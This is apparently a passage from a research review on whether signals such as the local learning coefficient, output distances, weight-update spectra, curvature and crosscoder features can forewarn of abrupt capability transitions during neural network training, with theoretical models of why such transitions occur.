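Experiments confirmed that the final LLC grows in proportion to both K, the number of hidden units, and p, the modulus (the number at which the addition wraps around). Doubling the width therefore doubles the LLC. Networks of every width tested learned to generalise, so the value alone is weak evidence of whether a network has done so. Like the entropy threshold of Truong and colleagues, it would need to be calibrated for each kind of network.

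Ji and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on timing in a real language model, using all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B. To complete a nested sequence of brackets, the model has to track how far back the last unmatched opening bracket is, and it gradually learns to represent this distance. Over the whole run, the sampler's estimates for individual components rose along with this representation, with a typical correlation of 0.75. But two curves that both rise during training will correlate whether or not one helps predict when the other will jump. A forecaster needs their changes from one checkpoint to the next to correlate, and that correlation was only 0.05.

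The team then confined its measurements to weight changes small enough to preserve the predictions. In that region, the LLC estimates at the end of training ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace, a standard measure of curvature, did (rank correlation 0.997). Changes in the Fisher trace between checkpoints correlated with changes in how much the model's predictions depended on each component, typically at 0.51. But replacing a component's own history with that of the median component still gave 0.50, so most of the correlation reflects a trend across the whole model. Both quantities also come from the same pair of checkpoints, so the correlation is evidence that they change together, but not that one changes first.

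### Heads that connected early

One observation from the language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied suggests advance notice. During the LM2 stage, between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to compose, meaning that second-layer heads started to read from the part of the representation that certain first-layer heads write to. The induction heads formed only after step 8,500. The researchers conclude that the foundations of the circuit were in place before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

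The gap of at least 2,000 steps would be a useful lead, but the LLC didn't supply it. The evidence is a composition score, which measures the overlap between what one head writes and what another reads:

score = ‖M W‖ / (‖M‖ ‖W‖)

The matrix W determines what the earlier head writes, and M is one of the matrices that determine what the later head reads. The LLC was also changing during LM2, but the model was learning common token sequences then, and the curve gave no sign that a circuit would form later. The researchers knew which heads to examine because they had already identified the finished circuit. They also plotted a few other heads for comparison, but too few to show how often two heads begin to compose without a circuit forming.

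Still, someone could compute composition scores without naming a skill. This model has eight heads in each of two layers, so there are 64 pairs of heads in different layers to watch for an unusual rise. Pythia-1B has eight heads in each of 16 layers, or 7,680 such pairs, so chance rises would be common and the alarm rule would have to allow for them. This signal would be based on how circuits are built, and the early composition in LM2 is a reason to try it.

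### Working out what changed

A change in the LLC doesn't show where in the model it happened or which inputs it concerns. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) narrowed the measurement in two ways in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. For the weight-refined LLC, the sampler moves only the weights of one component, such as an attention head. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on a chosen kind of text instead of the general training data. Researchers can combine the two to measure, for example, how tightly code constrains one head.

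They applied both to the language model from the earlier study. The curves for its 16 heads started similar and then diverged. An algorithm that grouped the curves by shape largely recovered the head types that the researchers had identified by other means, including previous-token heads and induction heads. The two induction heads ended with almost the same value on general text, but one had a much higher value on code. The researchers then disabled each head in turn and found that the one with the higher value on code mattered more for repeated patterns involving punctuation and special characters.

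Wang and colleagues suspected that heads in different layers start to cooperate during LM3 to predict more complicated token sequences. To test this, they measured the data-refined LLC on text generated by a one-layer model, which can learn only simple sequences. The values began to diverge from those on ordinary text at around LM3, which helped the team find a previously unknown circuit. On the same generated text, the values for the second-layer heads began to fall during LM5. So the stage that had seemed empty contains at least one change, but the team needed a carefully chosen dataset to see it.

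Choosing the component needn't require foresight, because a program can check them all. Choosing the data is harder. The researchers picked code and one-layer text because they already had a hypothesis. Someone looking for an unknown ability could use a wide range of datasets, but with 100 datasets and the 144 components that Ji and colleagues studied in Pythia-1B, each checkpoint would need 14,400 estimates. An ability that none of the datasets requires could still go unnoticed. The grouping of heads also used their complete curves, so it describes how they had developed by the end of training.

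Per-token susceptibilities need fewer choices. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced them to find structure inside a model from its responses to small changes. A sampler again varies the weights of one component, such as a head. A token's susceptibility is minus the covariance between the rise in overall loss and the loss on that token relative to the average. It is negative if changes to the head that harm predictions in general especially harm the prediction of this token, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. It is positive if the token becomes more likely when the head gets worse overall, in which case the head probably works against that prediction. With 16 heads, each token gets a list of 16 numbers, and tokens that the model handles in similar ways should get similar lists.

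These lists contain information that the loss doesn't, since *Structural Inference* reports only a very small correlation between a token's susceptibilities and its loss. *Embryology of a Language Model* used the lists to place tokens on a two-dimensional map at four checkpoints of the same 3-million-parameter model. Tokens that continue a repeated sequence moved away from the others as the induction circuit formed. A separate group of spaces and line breaks split off too, revealing a previously unnoticed structure connected with counting spaces. The researchers weren't expecting this structure, but they already had a category for spacing, because they had coloured the map by eight token patterns chosen beforehand, such as word endings and numbers.

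*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) does not need a list of patterns. It groups 780,000 susceptibility lists from Pythia-14M and finds hundreds of recognisable clusters, covering ordinary English, mathematics and code-like syntax. If the LLC showed developers that something had changed, they could compare the clusters from before and after the change to find out which tokens were involved.

Susceptibilities might also be useful for forecasting. POLCA groups tokens by falls in their loss, so it has little data to use before a fall. But every token has a list of susceptibilities at every checkpoint, even if the model still predicts that token badly. If the tokens that depend on a coming skill began to cluster before their loss fell, the cluster would be an early sign of the skill and give some information about its content. The published maps are too far apart in training to show whether this happens.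 They cover four checkpoints, at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, which are at or near the ends of LLC stages. A cluster that appears between two checkpoints could have formed before or after the skill.

### How large a model?

The stages come from very small models, and even there estimating the LLC took a lot of computation. Estimating it at every checkpoint of the 3-million-parameter language model took about 200 hours on an A100 data-centre chip. For the repeat runs, Hoogland and colleagues used fewer samples and needed about two hours each on Google's TPU chips. They found that the computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. At that rate, a billion-parameter model would take about 67,000 A100 hours by the first method, or about 700 TPU hours by the second, for the same number of checkpoints.

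Researchers have since applied these tools to much larger models, though for other purposes. In November 2026, Ji and colleagues listed the two largest. Urdshals and colleagues studied compression in Pythia-6.9B, and another team used susceptibilities to reduce bias in a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. Ji and colleagues' own study of Pythia-1B covers a complete set of checkpoints, but only for one bracket-matching task. The language model whose training Hoogland and colleagues divided into stages is about 2,000 times smaller than Pythia-6.9B, and it remains unclear whether a larger model's LLC curve would have meaningful plateaus.

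## Can shifts in outputs, weight updates or internal features flag an unspecified change?

The LLC describes the loss around one checkpoint at a time. Researchers can also track a model across checkpoints without naming a skill, by measuring how its outputs shift, how its weights move, or which internal features appear.

### Comparing outputs before and after

Physicists usually locate a phase transition by tracking a quantity that jumps there, as the density of water does at its boiling point. Choosing that quantity requires prior knowledge of the system. Some physicists therefore look for the point where the whole distribution of the system's states changes fastest. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models.

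Given a prompt, a model assigns a probability to every possible continuation x. To score a moment in training, the researchers average these probabilities over the L checkpoints before it, which gives p(x), and over the L checkpoints after it, which gives q(x). They then measure how far apart the two distributions are. Two of their measures are

total variation distance = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

linear dissimilarity = ½ Σ (p(x) − q(x))² / (p(x) + q(x))

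Both are 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no continuations. The linear dissimilarity reflects how well an ideal guesser could tell whether a text came from before or after the moment in question.

Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" 90 per cent of the time before some moment and 60 per cent after it. The total variation distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, and the linear dissimilarity is ½ × (0.09/1.5 + 0.09/0.5) = 0.12. If the same shift happens in three equal steps, each step has a total variation distance of 0.1 but a linear dissimilarity of only 0.01 to 0.02. The linear measure, which the researchers mostly used, therefore makes a sudden change stand out from a gradual one of the same total size.

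The method can find changes that nobody has specified. When the researchers prompted Pythia models with bare numbers, the outputs changed abruptly between the prompts "2020" and "2021", probably because "2020" is one token for these models and "2021" is two.

### Peaks that were single odd checkpoints

Arnold and colleagues looked for changes during training using Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. They sampled ten-token continuations of 20 passages of web text and seven very short prompts, such as "I", "?" and an empty prompt. When they compared outputs from the six checkpoints before each point in training with outputs from the six after it, the dissimilarity peaked at the start of training, when a model learns fastest, and again near step 80,000. The weights of one attention layer also changed quickly near step 80,000, and the researchers suggest that the two changes may be related.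 However, weights in other layers changed quickly near steps 20,000 and 40,000, where the researchers reported no peaks in these output curves.

With one checkpoint on each side, the short prompts gave clear peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. Each peak came from a single odd checkpoint, where the outputs changed sharply before returning to normal, or close to it, at the next one. Whether these oddities are connected to the changes in the weights is still unknown. Averaging over six checkpoints reduces the influence of an odd one, so the broader peak near step 80,000 may reflect a more lasting shift. But the researchers don't identify anything the model could do afterwards that it couldn't do before.

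Averaging also delays the score. To score the gap between steps 80,000 and 81,000 with six checkpoints on each side, an observer needs every checkpoint up to step 86,000, and at least one more to recognise a peak. With one checkpoint on each side, the score is available at step 81,000, but the observer can't yet tell an odd checkpoint from a lasting change. Either way, the method dates a change after it has happened, so it breaks the rule that a forecast may use only past checkpoints.

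The choice of prompts determines which changes the method can detect, and some peaks came at different steps for different prompts. A change of style can also produce a large distance without any new ability. Arnold and colleagues propose monitoring many prompts on different topics automatically. This would have an advantage over benchmarks because nobody would need to write a scoring rule or know the right answers, but someone would still have to choose the topics.

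### The spectrum of recent updates

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, measures how the weights move during training. The difference between two neighbouring checkpoints has one number per weight. Xu stacks the W most recent differences in a matrix and computes its singular values, as RankMe does for representations. If the weights keep moving along two main directions, two singular values stand out. Xu divides each value by the next, and the largest ratio marks the "spectral edge" between consistent movement and noise. For singular values of 10, 7, 4, 3.8 and 3.7, the ratios are 1.43, 1.75, 1.05 and 1.03, so the edge comes after the second singular value.

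Xu trained four language models with 51 million parameters on simple stories for 10,000 steps. In all four, the ratio at the edge rose, levelled off and collapsed at around step 7,500, when the validation loss was also levelling off. The loss moved one checkpoint (200 steps) before the ratio when the window W was 10, but one checkpoint after it when W was 20. The order also reversed in GPT-2 (124 million parameters) as the window grew from 10 updates to 30. Xu attributes the reversals to the longer history in a wider window. But a forecaster would have to choose the window in advance, and Xu's comparison also removes a trend fitted to the whole series, which a forecaster would not yet have.

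In the GPT-2 experiment, Xu deliberately switched the training text from one web collection to another at step 17,800. Three detection methods applied to the ratio dated the switch 200 to 400 steps late. The validation loss had already fallen from 3.291 to 3.162 between the checkpoints at steps 17,600 and 17,800. Xu acknowledges that the spectral edge has no practical advantage over the validation loss for this model.

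The case for the signal therefore rests on grokking, where the training loss gives little information. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers on modular arithmetic and tracked the gap between the squares of the second and third singular values of recent updates. The gap shrank before grokking in all 12 runs that grokked, by a factor of 40 on average, and in only one of 12 controls. But the controls had no weight decay, which might explain the difference. Xu also measured the shrinkage from the gap's peak to its value at the grokking step, a step that nobody knows beforehand.

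*Spectral Edge Dynamics* also cites a lead of 1,700 steps from this work. In the modular-arithmetic paper, Xu measured that lead in the singular values of an attention weight matrix, which he explicitly distinguished from the singular values of the updates. In the later study of early warnings, Xu found that the corresponding change in the weight matrix came after grokking on SCAN and on a bracket-matching task.

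### Curvature before grokking

The commutator defect, which gave the early alarms on SCAN, compares the weights after two training steps taken in either order:

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖)

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the two sets of weights, g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches at the starting point, and η is the step size. If the gradients are constant near the starting point, the order of the batches makes no difference and D is zero. If the loss surface curves, the first step changes the gradient used in the second, and D grows.

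In all 12 modular arithmetic runs that grokked, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before accuracy on unseen examples reached 90 per cent. The networks had about 290,000 parameters and grokked, on average, between steps 1,900 and 3,400, depending on the operation. An alarm set to go off at step 1,000 in every run would have come 900 to 2,400 steps before those averages.

In Xu's modular-arithmetic runs, the defect eventually grew at least 513-fold when the network grokked, but at most 47-fold on the two operations that never grokked. Raising the threshold from tenfold to a hundredfold would therefore separate the two groups. But the curves overlap early in training, and a higher threshold would shorten the lead time by an amount that Xu doesn't report.

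Xu also fitted formulas for the lead time. For SCAN,

lead = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18

The formula fits the 11 runs closely (R² = 0.99), but a forecaster can't apply it directly, because its input is the step at which grokking occurs. It also fails in slow runs. If grokking comes later than about step 39,000, the formula gives a lead longer than the run up to that point. For the slowest run, which grokked at step 115,000, it gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, but the true lead was 112,000.

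The timing of the alarm can even be misleading. In three runs on the bracket-matching task with the same learning rate, the run with the earliest alarm grokked last. The alarms came at steps 1,000, 9,000 and 13,500, and grokking came at steps 44,000, 32,000 and 29,000 respectively.

Xu's interventions suggest that curvature is connected with grokking but doesn't determine when it happens. When Xu partly confined the updates to 16 directions along which the weights had mainly moved, grokking on modular arithmetic came several hundred steps later. Using 16 random directions instead made little difference. Pushing the weights along the commutator direction did not make grokking happen earlier.

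In these three papers, Xu did not test the update spectrum or the defect on an unspecified transition. Xu arranged every event, either by training on a task known to produce grokking or by switching the dataset.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Signals from the weights give little idea of what is changing, whereas internal features can be much more informative. A feature is a direction in a model's representations that is active on recognisable inputs, such as plural nouns. Researchers find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each representation from a few of them. But a feature at one checkpoint doesn't automatically correspond to a feature at another, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, so dictionaries learned at different checkpoints are hard to compare.

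A crosscoder solves this by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. For each token x, the crosscoder combines the representations from every checkpoint into one list of feature activations f(x). It then rebuilds the representation at checkpoint t as

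â_t(x) = W_t f(x) + b_t

Each feature has its own column in the matrix W_t. The column's length shows how strongly the feature is present at checkpoint t, and a length near zero means the feature is absent. Plotting this length over training shows when the feature appeared, without anyone having to name the feature first.

Some features existed in the untrained network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some slowly. In a sample of 100 features, those that a language model rated as more complex tended to peak later, though the correlation was only 0.31.

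This is a detailed record of what happened, but it relies on later checkpoints. The activations f(x) use every checkpoint, so the evidence for a feature at step 1,000 comes partly from the model at step 143,000. Using the method during training would require either retraining it as new checkpoints arrived or designing it differently. Ge and colleagues also note that memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

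New features are also too common to serve as an alarm on their own. The largest dictionary has 98,304 features, or about 3,000 for each interval between checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) compared checkpoints of Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Accuracy on subject–verb agreement hardly changed between the last two, but many of the features that mattered for the task were specific to one or the other. An alarm based on those features would have detected a change in how the model did the task, but no new ability.

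### Do features appear before behaviour?

The features that crosscoders have found seem to appear too late to flag the best-known transition, the formation of induction heads. Ge and colleagues found that previous-token features in Pythia-6.9B arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while induction features mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But induction heads form at around step 2,000 in Pythia-410M. The comparison isn't exact, because the crosscoder covered only one layer of a larger model and the researchers used a strict rule to identify induction features. Still, it doesn't support the idea that features appear before the ability.

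Ge and colleagues connected features to behaviour. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared before those that detect the end of the intervening phrase. Removing a few dozen important features disrupted performance on the tasks they studied. But they chose the tasks beforehand and ranked the features by their importance across all the checkpoints. They didn't test whether a feature's appearance predicted a later improvement.

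Classifiers trained on labelled examples, like those Billa used, provide the better evidence that a model contains information before that information affects its behaviour. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained one to tell from Pythia-6.9B's representations whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. The classifier was almost perfect by step 512 of the model's training, when the model still chose between "is" and "are" no better than chance. Part of the delay occurs because the model also has to learn the readout, the matrix that turns the final representation into a score for each token.

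The lead is short and depends on the training settings. Pythia-1B already chose the right verb form about 80 per cent of the time at step 1,000. On a different task, predicting how common the next token would be, He and colleagues changed only the readout's learning rate in models with 31 million parameters. The gap between the classifier and the model's outputs closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and by step 2,048 at a quarter of that rate.

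*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) reports a similar gap in a model that reuses its layers to reason. An internal measure exceeded a threshold set in advance to rule out confounding, while accuracy on new two-step questions was only 2.5 per cent. This result also concerns a skill the researchers chose, and the paper calls the conclusion it supports "narrow".

He and colleagues also used a crosscoder that needs only the readout's weights at each checkpoint, without labels or text. It located a reorganisation between steps 512 and 1,600 in three Pythia models, but its result for OLMo-2-7B wasn't statistically significant. The Pythia reorganisation, like the early collapse in RankMe that Billa reported, happens before a model learns most of what it will learn, so it can't indicate which ability will come next.

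The range of contexts in which a feature is active early in training can help predict whether it will last. In Pythia-160M, 43 per cent of the features active in the broadest range of contexts at step 1,000 survived, compared with 0.6 per cent of the narrowest, according to *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026). This prediction concerns features that already exist, but a forecast of a new ability would need to work for features that haven't formed yet.

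### Access, cost, delay and content

| Signal | Access needed | Cost | Delay | Information about content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output distance | Samples and token probabilities | 1,536 short samples per prompt at each checkpoint | One to six later checkpoints, plus one to confirm a peak | Which prompts have new outputs |
| Update spectrum | Weights at successive checkpoints | Low once the updates are available | 200–400 steps in the dataset test | At most, which layers are involved |
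| Commutator defect | Current weights and training batches | Four forward and backward passes per sample, with several samples per measurement | None beyond the gap between measurements | None |
| Crosscoder features | Internal representations at every checkpoint | About 6–12 A100 hours for two or three checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model | Needs the later checkpoints | Texts that activate each feature |

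Random projection could solve the storage problem for the update spectrum, but the error it introduces could hide much of the signal. Xu used it to compress each GPT-2 update to 100 numbers, with an average error of 5.7 per cent in the ratio. The ratio in that model averaged only about 1.08, and a value of 1 would mean there was no edge.

The commutator defect is the only one of the four with a tested alarm rule that uses only past measurements, but it doesn't indicate what the coming change will be. Crosscoders provide the most information, but they also depend the most on later checkpoints. A developer could use a signal that takes little compute to measure to decide when to save extra checkpoints, then train a crosscoder on a few from before and after the alarm. This would help identify a change soon after it happened, if the signal responded to it.

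## In theory, when can a signal see a change coming without knowing what it is?

Every signal described so far measures the model's present or past state, so it can warn of a transition only if the approaching change has already altered something in the model. Whether this happens depends on what causes the transition, and the outcome differs across four simple mechanisms.

### A balance point that becomes unstable

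Suppose a is the strength of some new component in a network, such as a circuit, and that it starts at zero. The simplest equation in which such a component can suddenly take hold is

da/dt = r·a − a³

While r is negative, any small disturbance dies away. With r = −0.01 per step, a disturbance shrinks to 37 per cent of its size in 100 steps, and with r = −0.001 the same recovery takes 1,000 steps. Once r passes zero, a moves away from zero towards √r or −√r. Recovery therefore slows before the change, as r approaches zero, which is known as critical slowing down. Random noise also pushes a further from zero as r approaches zero, with the variance of a proportional to 1/|r|.

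An observer can measure r without knowing what a does. The equation describes gradient descent on a loss of −½ra² + ¼a⁴, so r is minus the curvature of the loss at a = 0. In this case, present measurements contain a warning if r changes slowly and the observer measures the curvature in the right direction.

How early a warning comes depends heavily on which direction the observer measures. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, analysed a related kind of tipping point in systems with many dimensions. If an observer measures a mixture of the critical direction and stable ones, fluctuations in the stable ones can hide the warning until very late. In the equation above, suppose r rises from −1 to 0 and an alarm goes off when the measured variance is 50 per cent above its starting value. An observer who measures a alone gets the alarm a third of the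 way to the transition. If unrelated fluctuations add ten times the initial variance of a, the alarm comes 85 per cent of the way there, and if they add a hundred times as much, 98 per cent.

A network has millions of directions, so an overall average would dilute the signal far more than this. Searching for the least stable direction would avoid this problem, but a network always has many directions with almost no curvature because of unused weights, and most of them don't lead to a transition. Noise can also tip a system before r reaches zero, and Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen point out that such a jump may come before anyone has enough data to calculate the warning.

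### Yang's bifurcation account

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, applied this kind of equation to the emergence of concepts in neural networks. The method attaches a probe to the network's internal representations. The probe describes them as a mixture of K round clouds, all with the same variance 1/β, and learns the clouds' centres and β as training goes on. It has no influence on the network. At first all the centres sit together at the average representation. If the representations have variance σ² along some direction, the curvature of the probe's loss for moving the centres apart in that direction is

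(β/K)(1 − βσ²)

This becomes negative when β exceeds 1/σ², which happens first in the direction with the largest variance. The critical value β_c is therefore 1 divided by the largest variance. If that variance is 4, β_c is 0.25. When the ratio β/β_c passes 1, the clouds have become narrower than the spread of the data, and their centres start to separate. Computing the ratio doesn't require labels or choosing a skill.

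The ratio gave little useful warning of grokking. Yang trained one-layer transformers on modular addition and averaged the results over three random seeds:

| Weight decay | Share of examples used for training | Step at which β/β_c passed 1 | Step at which the network grokked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30% | 37 | 8,900 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 36 | 38,150 |
| 0 | 30% | 36 | Not within 50,000 steps |
| 1.0 | 50% | 54 | 1,250 |

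The ratio passed 1 at about the same step whether the network grokked early, late or not at all, and it rose highest in the networks that never grokked. With more training examples, it passed 1 later but grokking came much sooner. Yang interprets the crossing as the moment when a network becomes "eligible to grok", and argues that the ratio and the weight decay together predict when the network will grok. But the timing comes from a formula fitted to networks that had already grokked, in which the delay is proportional to weight decay raised to the power −1.23. For the networks in the last row, that formula gives a delay of about 9,000 steps.

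The result may be poor partly because the crossing is an instability of the probe, not the network. It shows that the representations have spread out relative to the clouds, which can happen when no new ability is close. The starting value of β also affects when the crossing occurs. Raw Pythia activations vary so much in one direction that the probe starts beyond the critical point and never visibly crosses it.

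Yang's tests on image encoders trained without labels are more encouraging. Each of two changes to the training procedure moved the ratio away from a normal run's by epoch 2, while clustering accuracy diverged only around epoch 10. One encoder ended at about 25 per cent accuracy and the other at 70 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the normal run, so the early shift did not show whether the encoder would end up better or worse than normal. Yang ran each condition once and chose the thresholds afterwards.

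In another experiment, Yang trained sparse autoencoders on a frozen Pythia model and measured each feature's purity, or how consistently it responded to one part of speech. The tenth of features with the highest purity after 5 per cent of training ended with an average of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the lowest tenth. Early purity therefore predicted the final purity of individual features, but measuring it requires part-of-speech labels, and the language model itself wasn't learning.

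Other researchers also describe grokking as an instability. Truong and colleagues consider their formula for the remaining time consistent with critical slowing down, which concerns how a system recovers from small disturbances. But the formula doesn't measure that recovery, and it implies that entropy falls faster as grokking approaches. Distance from the entropy threshold also explains only about half the variation in remaining time (R² = 0.54). In Xu's account, the weights settle into a few directions, become unstable in others and then escape. But the commutator defect grew by a comparable amount when Xu trained the same tasks without weight decay, and those networks did not generalise. Xu concludes that growing curvature isn't enough to produce grokking.

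### Growth that hardly affects the loss

Once r is positive, the new component can still take a long time to become noticeable. Suppose it starts at 0.001, grows by 0.1 per cent per step and has its full effect at a size of 1. Its size after t steps is

a(t) = 0.001 × e^(0.001t)

It reaches 0.1 after about 4,600 steps and would reach 1 after about 6,900. If its effect on the loss is proportional to a², at 0.1 it has had only 1 per cent of its full effect. For a skill that will eventually lower the average loss by 0.002 nats, that is a drop of 0.00002 nats, so the loss still looks flat two-thirds of the way through the growth period.

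The weights do contain a warning in this case, because someone who had isolated the component could measure it at two checkpoints, calculate its growth rate and extrapolate. The final size would have little effect on the forecast, since halving it would bring the date forward by only about 700 steps. An error in the growth rate would matter more, because a rate 10 per cent lower makes the remaining wait about 11 per cent longer.

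Research on sparse parity provided the evidence that networks can learn this way. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on the odd-or-even bit puzzles described earlier. Two results count against the explanation that error drops suddenly because training searches at random until it finds the right bits. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and in a million trials none did. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights and much less on which examples the network saw.

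Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that, in several set-ups, the gradient is slightly different for the relevant bits from the start, so training can gradually amplify them. They tracked this progress by measuring the furthest any weight had moved from its initial value. This measure rose during the plateau and distinguished real learning from training on noise. It is also task-agnostic, because it can be computed without knowing which bits are relevant. In a language model, though, weights move for many reasons at once, so the largest movement would probably have little to do with the next transition.

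Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, proved a more general result for two-layer networks. The network has to learn a function that depends on only a few directions in its input. To find out which directions the network responds to, Kumar uses the average gradient outer product:

G = average over inputs of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

Here ∇f(x) measures how the output f changes as each part of the input changes. The leading eigenvectors of G are the input directions that affect the output most. Multiplying the output by a constant doesn't change these directions, so they can reveal what a network is learning while its output is still tiny. In these two-layer networks, making all the weights ten times smaller makes the output a hundred times smaller, so the directions can change a great deal before the loss does.

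Kumar's theorem covers a particular family of target functions, with normally distributed inputs and very small initial weights. With high probability, the loss stays near 1, its value when the network always outputs zero, while the network learns every relevant direction. During this plateau, an alignment score that runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the least well-learned direction rises by at least 0.5. Freezing the hidden units at that point and fitting new output weights of limited size gives an error more than 0.399 lower than doing the same at the start. The network's own loss falls later in the same run.

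Kumar also ran experiments with 21 target functions and 50 sets of initial weights for each. For one function that the theorem doesn't cover, the average alignment rose from 0.028 to 0.986 in 200 updates and the refitted error fell from 0.829 to 0.455, while the loss stayed near 1.

These results show that most of the learning can happen while the loss is flat, but using them to warn of a coming change would take more work. The alignment score compares G with the correct directions, which Kumar knew. An observer without that knowledge could still compute G and watch for its leading directions to settle. Refitting the output weights also doesn't require naming a skill, because it uses the ordinary training targets, but in a language model a narrow skill would hardly affect the average result. The mathematics also doesn't predict when the loss will drop. In a second theorem, about networks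 with gated units, Kumar proves that the leading direction aligns during the plateau, but not that the loss later falls.

Transformers can show the same pattern. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. Between steps 50 and 150 the loss barely fell, but the share of attention on the correct positions rose noticeably. Strengthening attention to those positions made the loss drop sooner, and weakening it delayed the drop. Measuring this attention requires knowing the correct positions, but two more general signals also changed during the plateau. The model's outputs became less repetitive, and its internal representations, which had been nearly parallel, began to diverge. Gopalani and Hu found similar repetition and collapse early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, so these signals have the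 same weakness as warnings as the early collapse in RankMe.

### A better solution elsewhere

A third possibility is that two quite different solutions compete, and the balance between them shifts as data accumulate. Singular learning theory describes this with the free energy formula, which in simplified form is

F = nL + λ ln n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is a solution's average loss and λ is its LLC, the measure of complexity described earlier. In Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, most of the probability goes to the region with the lowest F. Suppose solution 1 is simple but inaccurate, and solution 2 is more complex but more accurate. They have equal free energy when

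nL₁ + λ₁ ln n = nL₂ + λ₂ ln n

and rearranging gives

n / ln n = (λ₂ − λ₁) / (L₁ − L₂)

If the LLCs differ by 10 and the losses by 0.01, the right-hand side is 1,000 and the switch comes at about n = 9,100 examples. The switch is also abrupt. The simpler solution is still about 100 times more probable at 8,600 examples, but the more complex one is about 100 times more probable by 9,640.

Measuring the current solution gives only L₁ and λ₁. If solution 2's loss were lower by 0.02 instead of 0.01, the switch would come at about 4,200 examples, but every measurement of solution 1 would be the same. An observer therefore can't calculate the switching point without knowing the loss and LLC of a solution that the model hasn't reached.

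Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) could test the formula in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* because they had worked out the competing solutions mathematically. Their small network compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. In one solution the weights form a pentagon, with a loss of 0.069 and an LLC of 7, and in another they form a hexagon, with a loss of 0.048 and an LLC of 8.5. The researchers used a version of the formula that includes smaller terms to predict that the probability would shift from pentagon to hexagon at around 600 examples. When they sampled from the Bayesian distribution, the shift came between 600 and 700.

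But they never saw ordinary gradient training make this switch. Bayesian inference compares all regions at once, while gradient training follows a single path and may never reach a distant solution, even a better one. Chen and colleagues stress that there is "no necessary relation" between the two kinds of transition. They propose that each transition in gradient training has a Bayesian counterpart, but not that every Bayesian transition has a counterpart in gradient training. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) suggests connecting the two by adjusting the Bayesian probabilities for how easily training can reach each region. For now the formula applies to gradient training only by analogy, and Hoogland and colleagues also say the general connection is not yet understood.

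The analogy has had some success. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained transformers on a fixed set of regression tasks. With an intermediate number of tasks, the models first approached a general method that also worked on new tasks, then moved towards a method specialised to the tasks in the set. The specialised method had lower loss and, as the number of tasks grew, a higher LLC, as the formula would suggest. With many tasks, however, the models never left the general method, although the formula implies they eventually should. The main terms also can't explain grokking, where a network moves to a simpler solution with about the same training loss.

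*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) uses a similar trade-off to model when transformers switch from generalising to memorising. In both studies, researchers had already identified the two competing strategies. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the analogy to reinforcement learning and predicts that the LLC rises during a transition, which would help detect the transition but not forecast it.

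A network trained by gradient descent still has to move from one solution to the other, so its weights will change before it arrives. If random variation between batches carries it over a barrier, that change may begin only shortly before the switch.

### Training that hasn't happened yet

Some changes depend on data or a training stage still to come. Two identical copies of a checkpoint might next be trained on different data, one on code and the other on poetry. Before that training, every measurement of the two models is the same, so no signal computed from them can show which is about to get better at programming.

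The data can determine which solution a model adopts, as well as how quickly it learns. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, transformers trained on 128 or fewer tasks ended up with the specialised method, and those trained on 362 or more with the general one. Training settings can matter just as much, as Yang found in runs with different weight decay. Even a good forecast from the current model therefore depends on training continuing in the same way.

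But developers usually know what they plan to do next. They can inspect the new data or briefly train a copy of the model on a sample of it. Neither method requires naming a skill, though both use information that the current model doesn't contain.

### Which mechanism fits real transitions?

Gradual growth under a flat loss has the best support. It fits the experiments on parity and on adding neighbouring numbers, and Nanda and colleagues and Hoogland and colleagues both saw circuits developing before the models' behaviour changed. Local instability is compatible with this explanation, since it can explain why the growth starts. Competition between solutions may explain which one the model ends up with, but the evidence that it governs gradient training is weaker. Changes that follow fine-tuning on new data, such as the emergent misalignment studied by Nghiem and colleagues, depend on training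 that the original model has not yet had.

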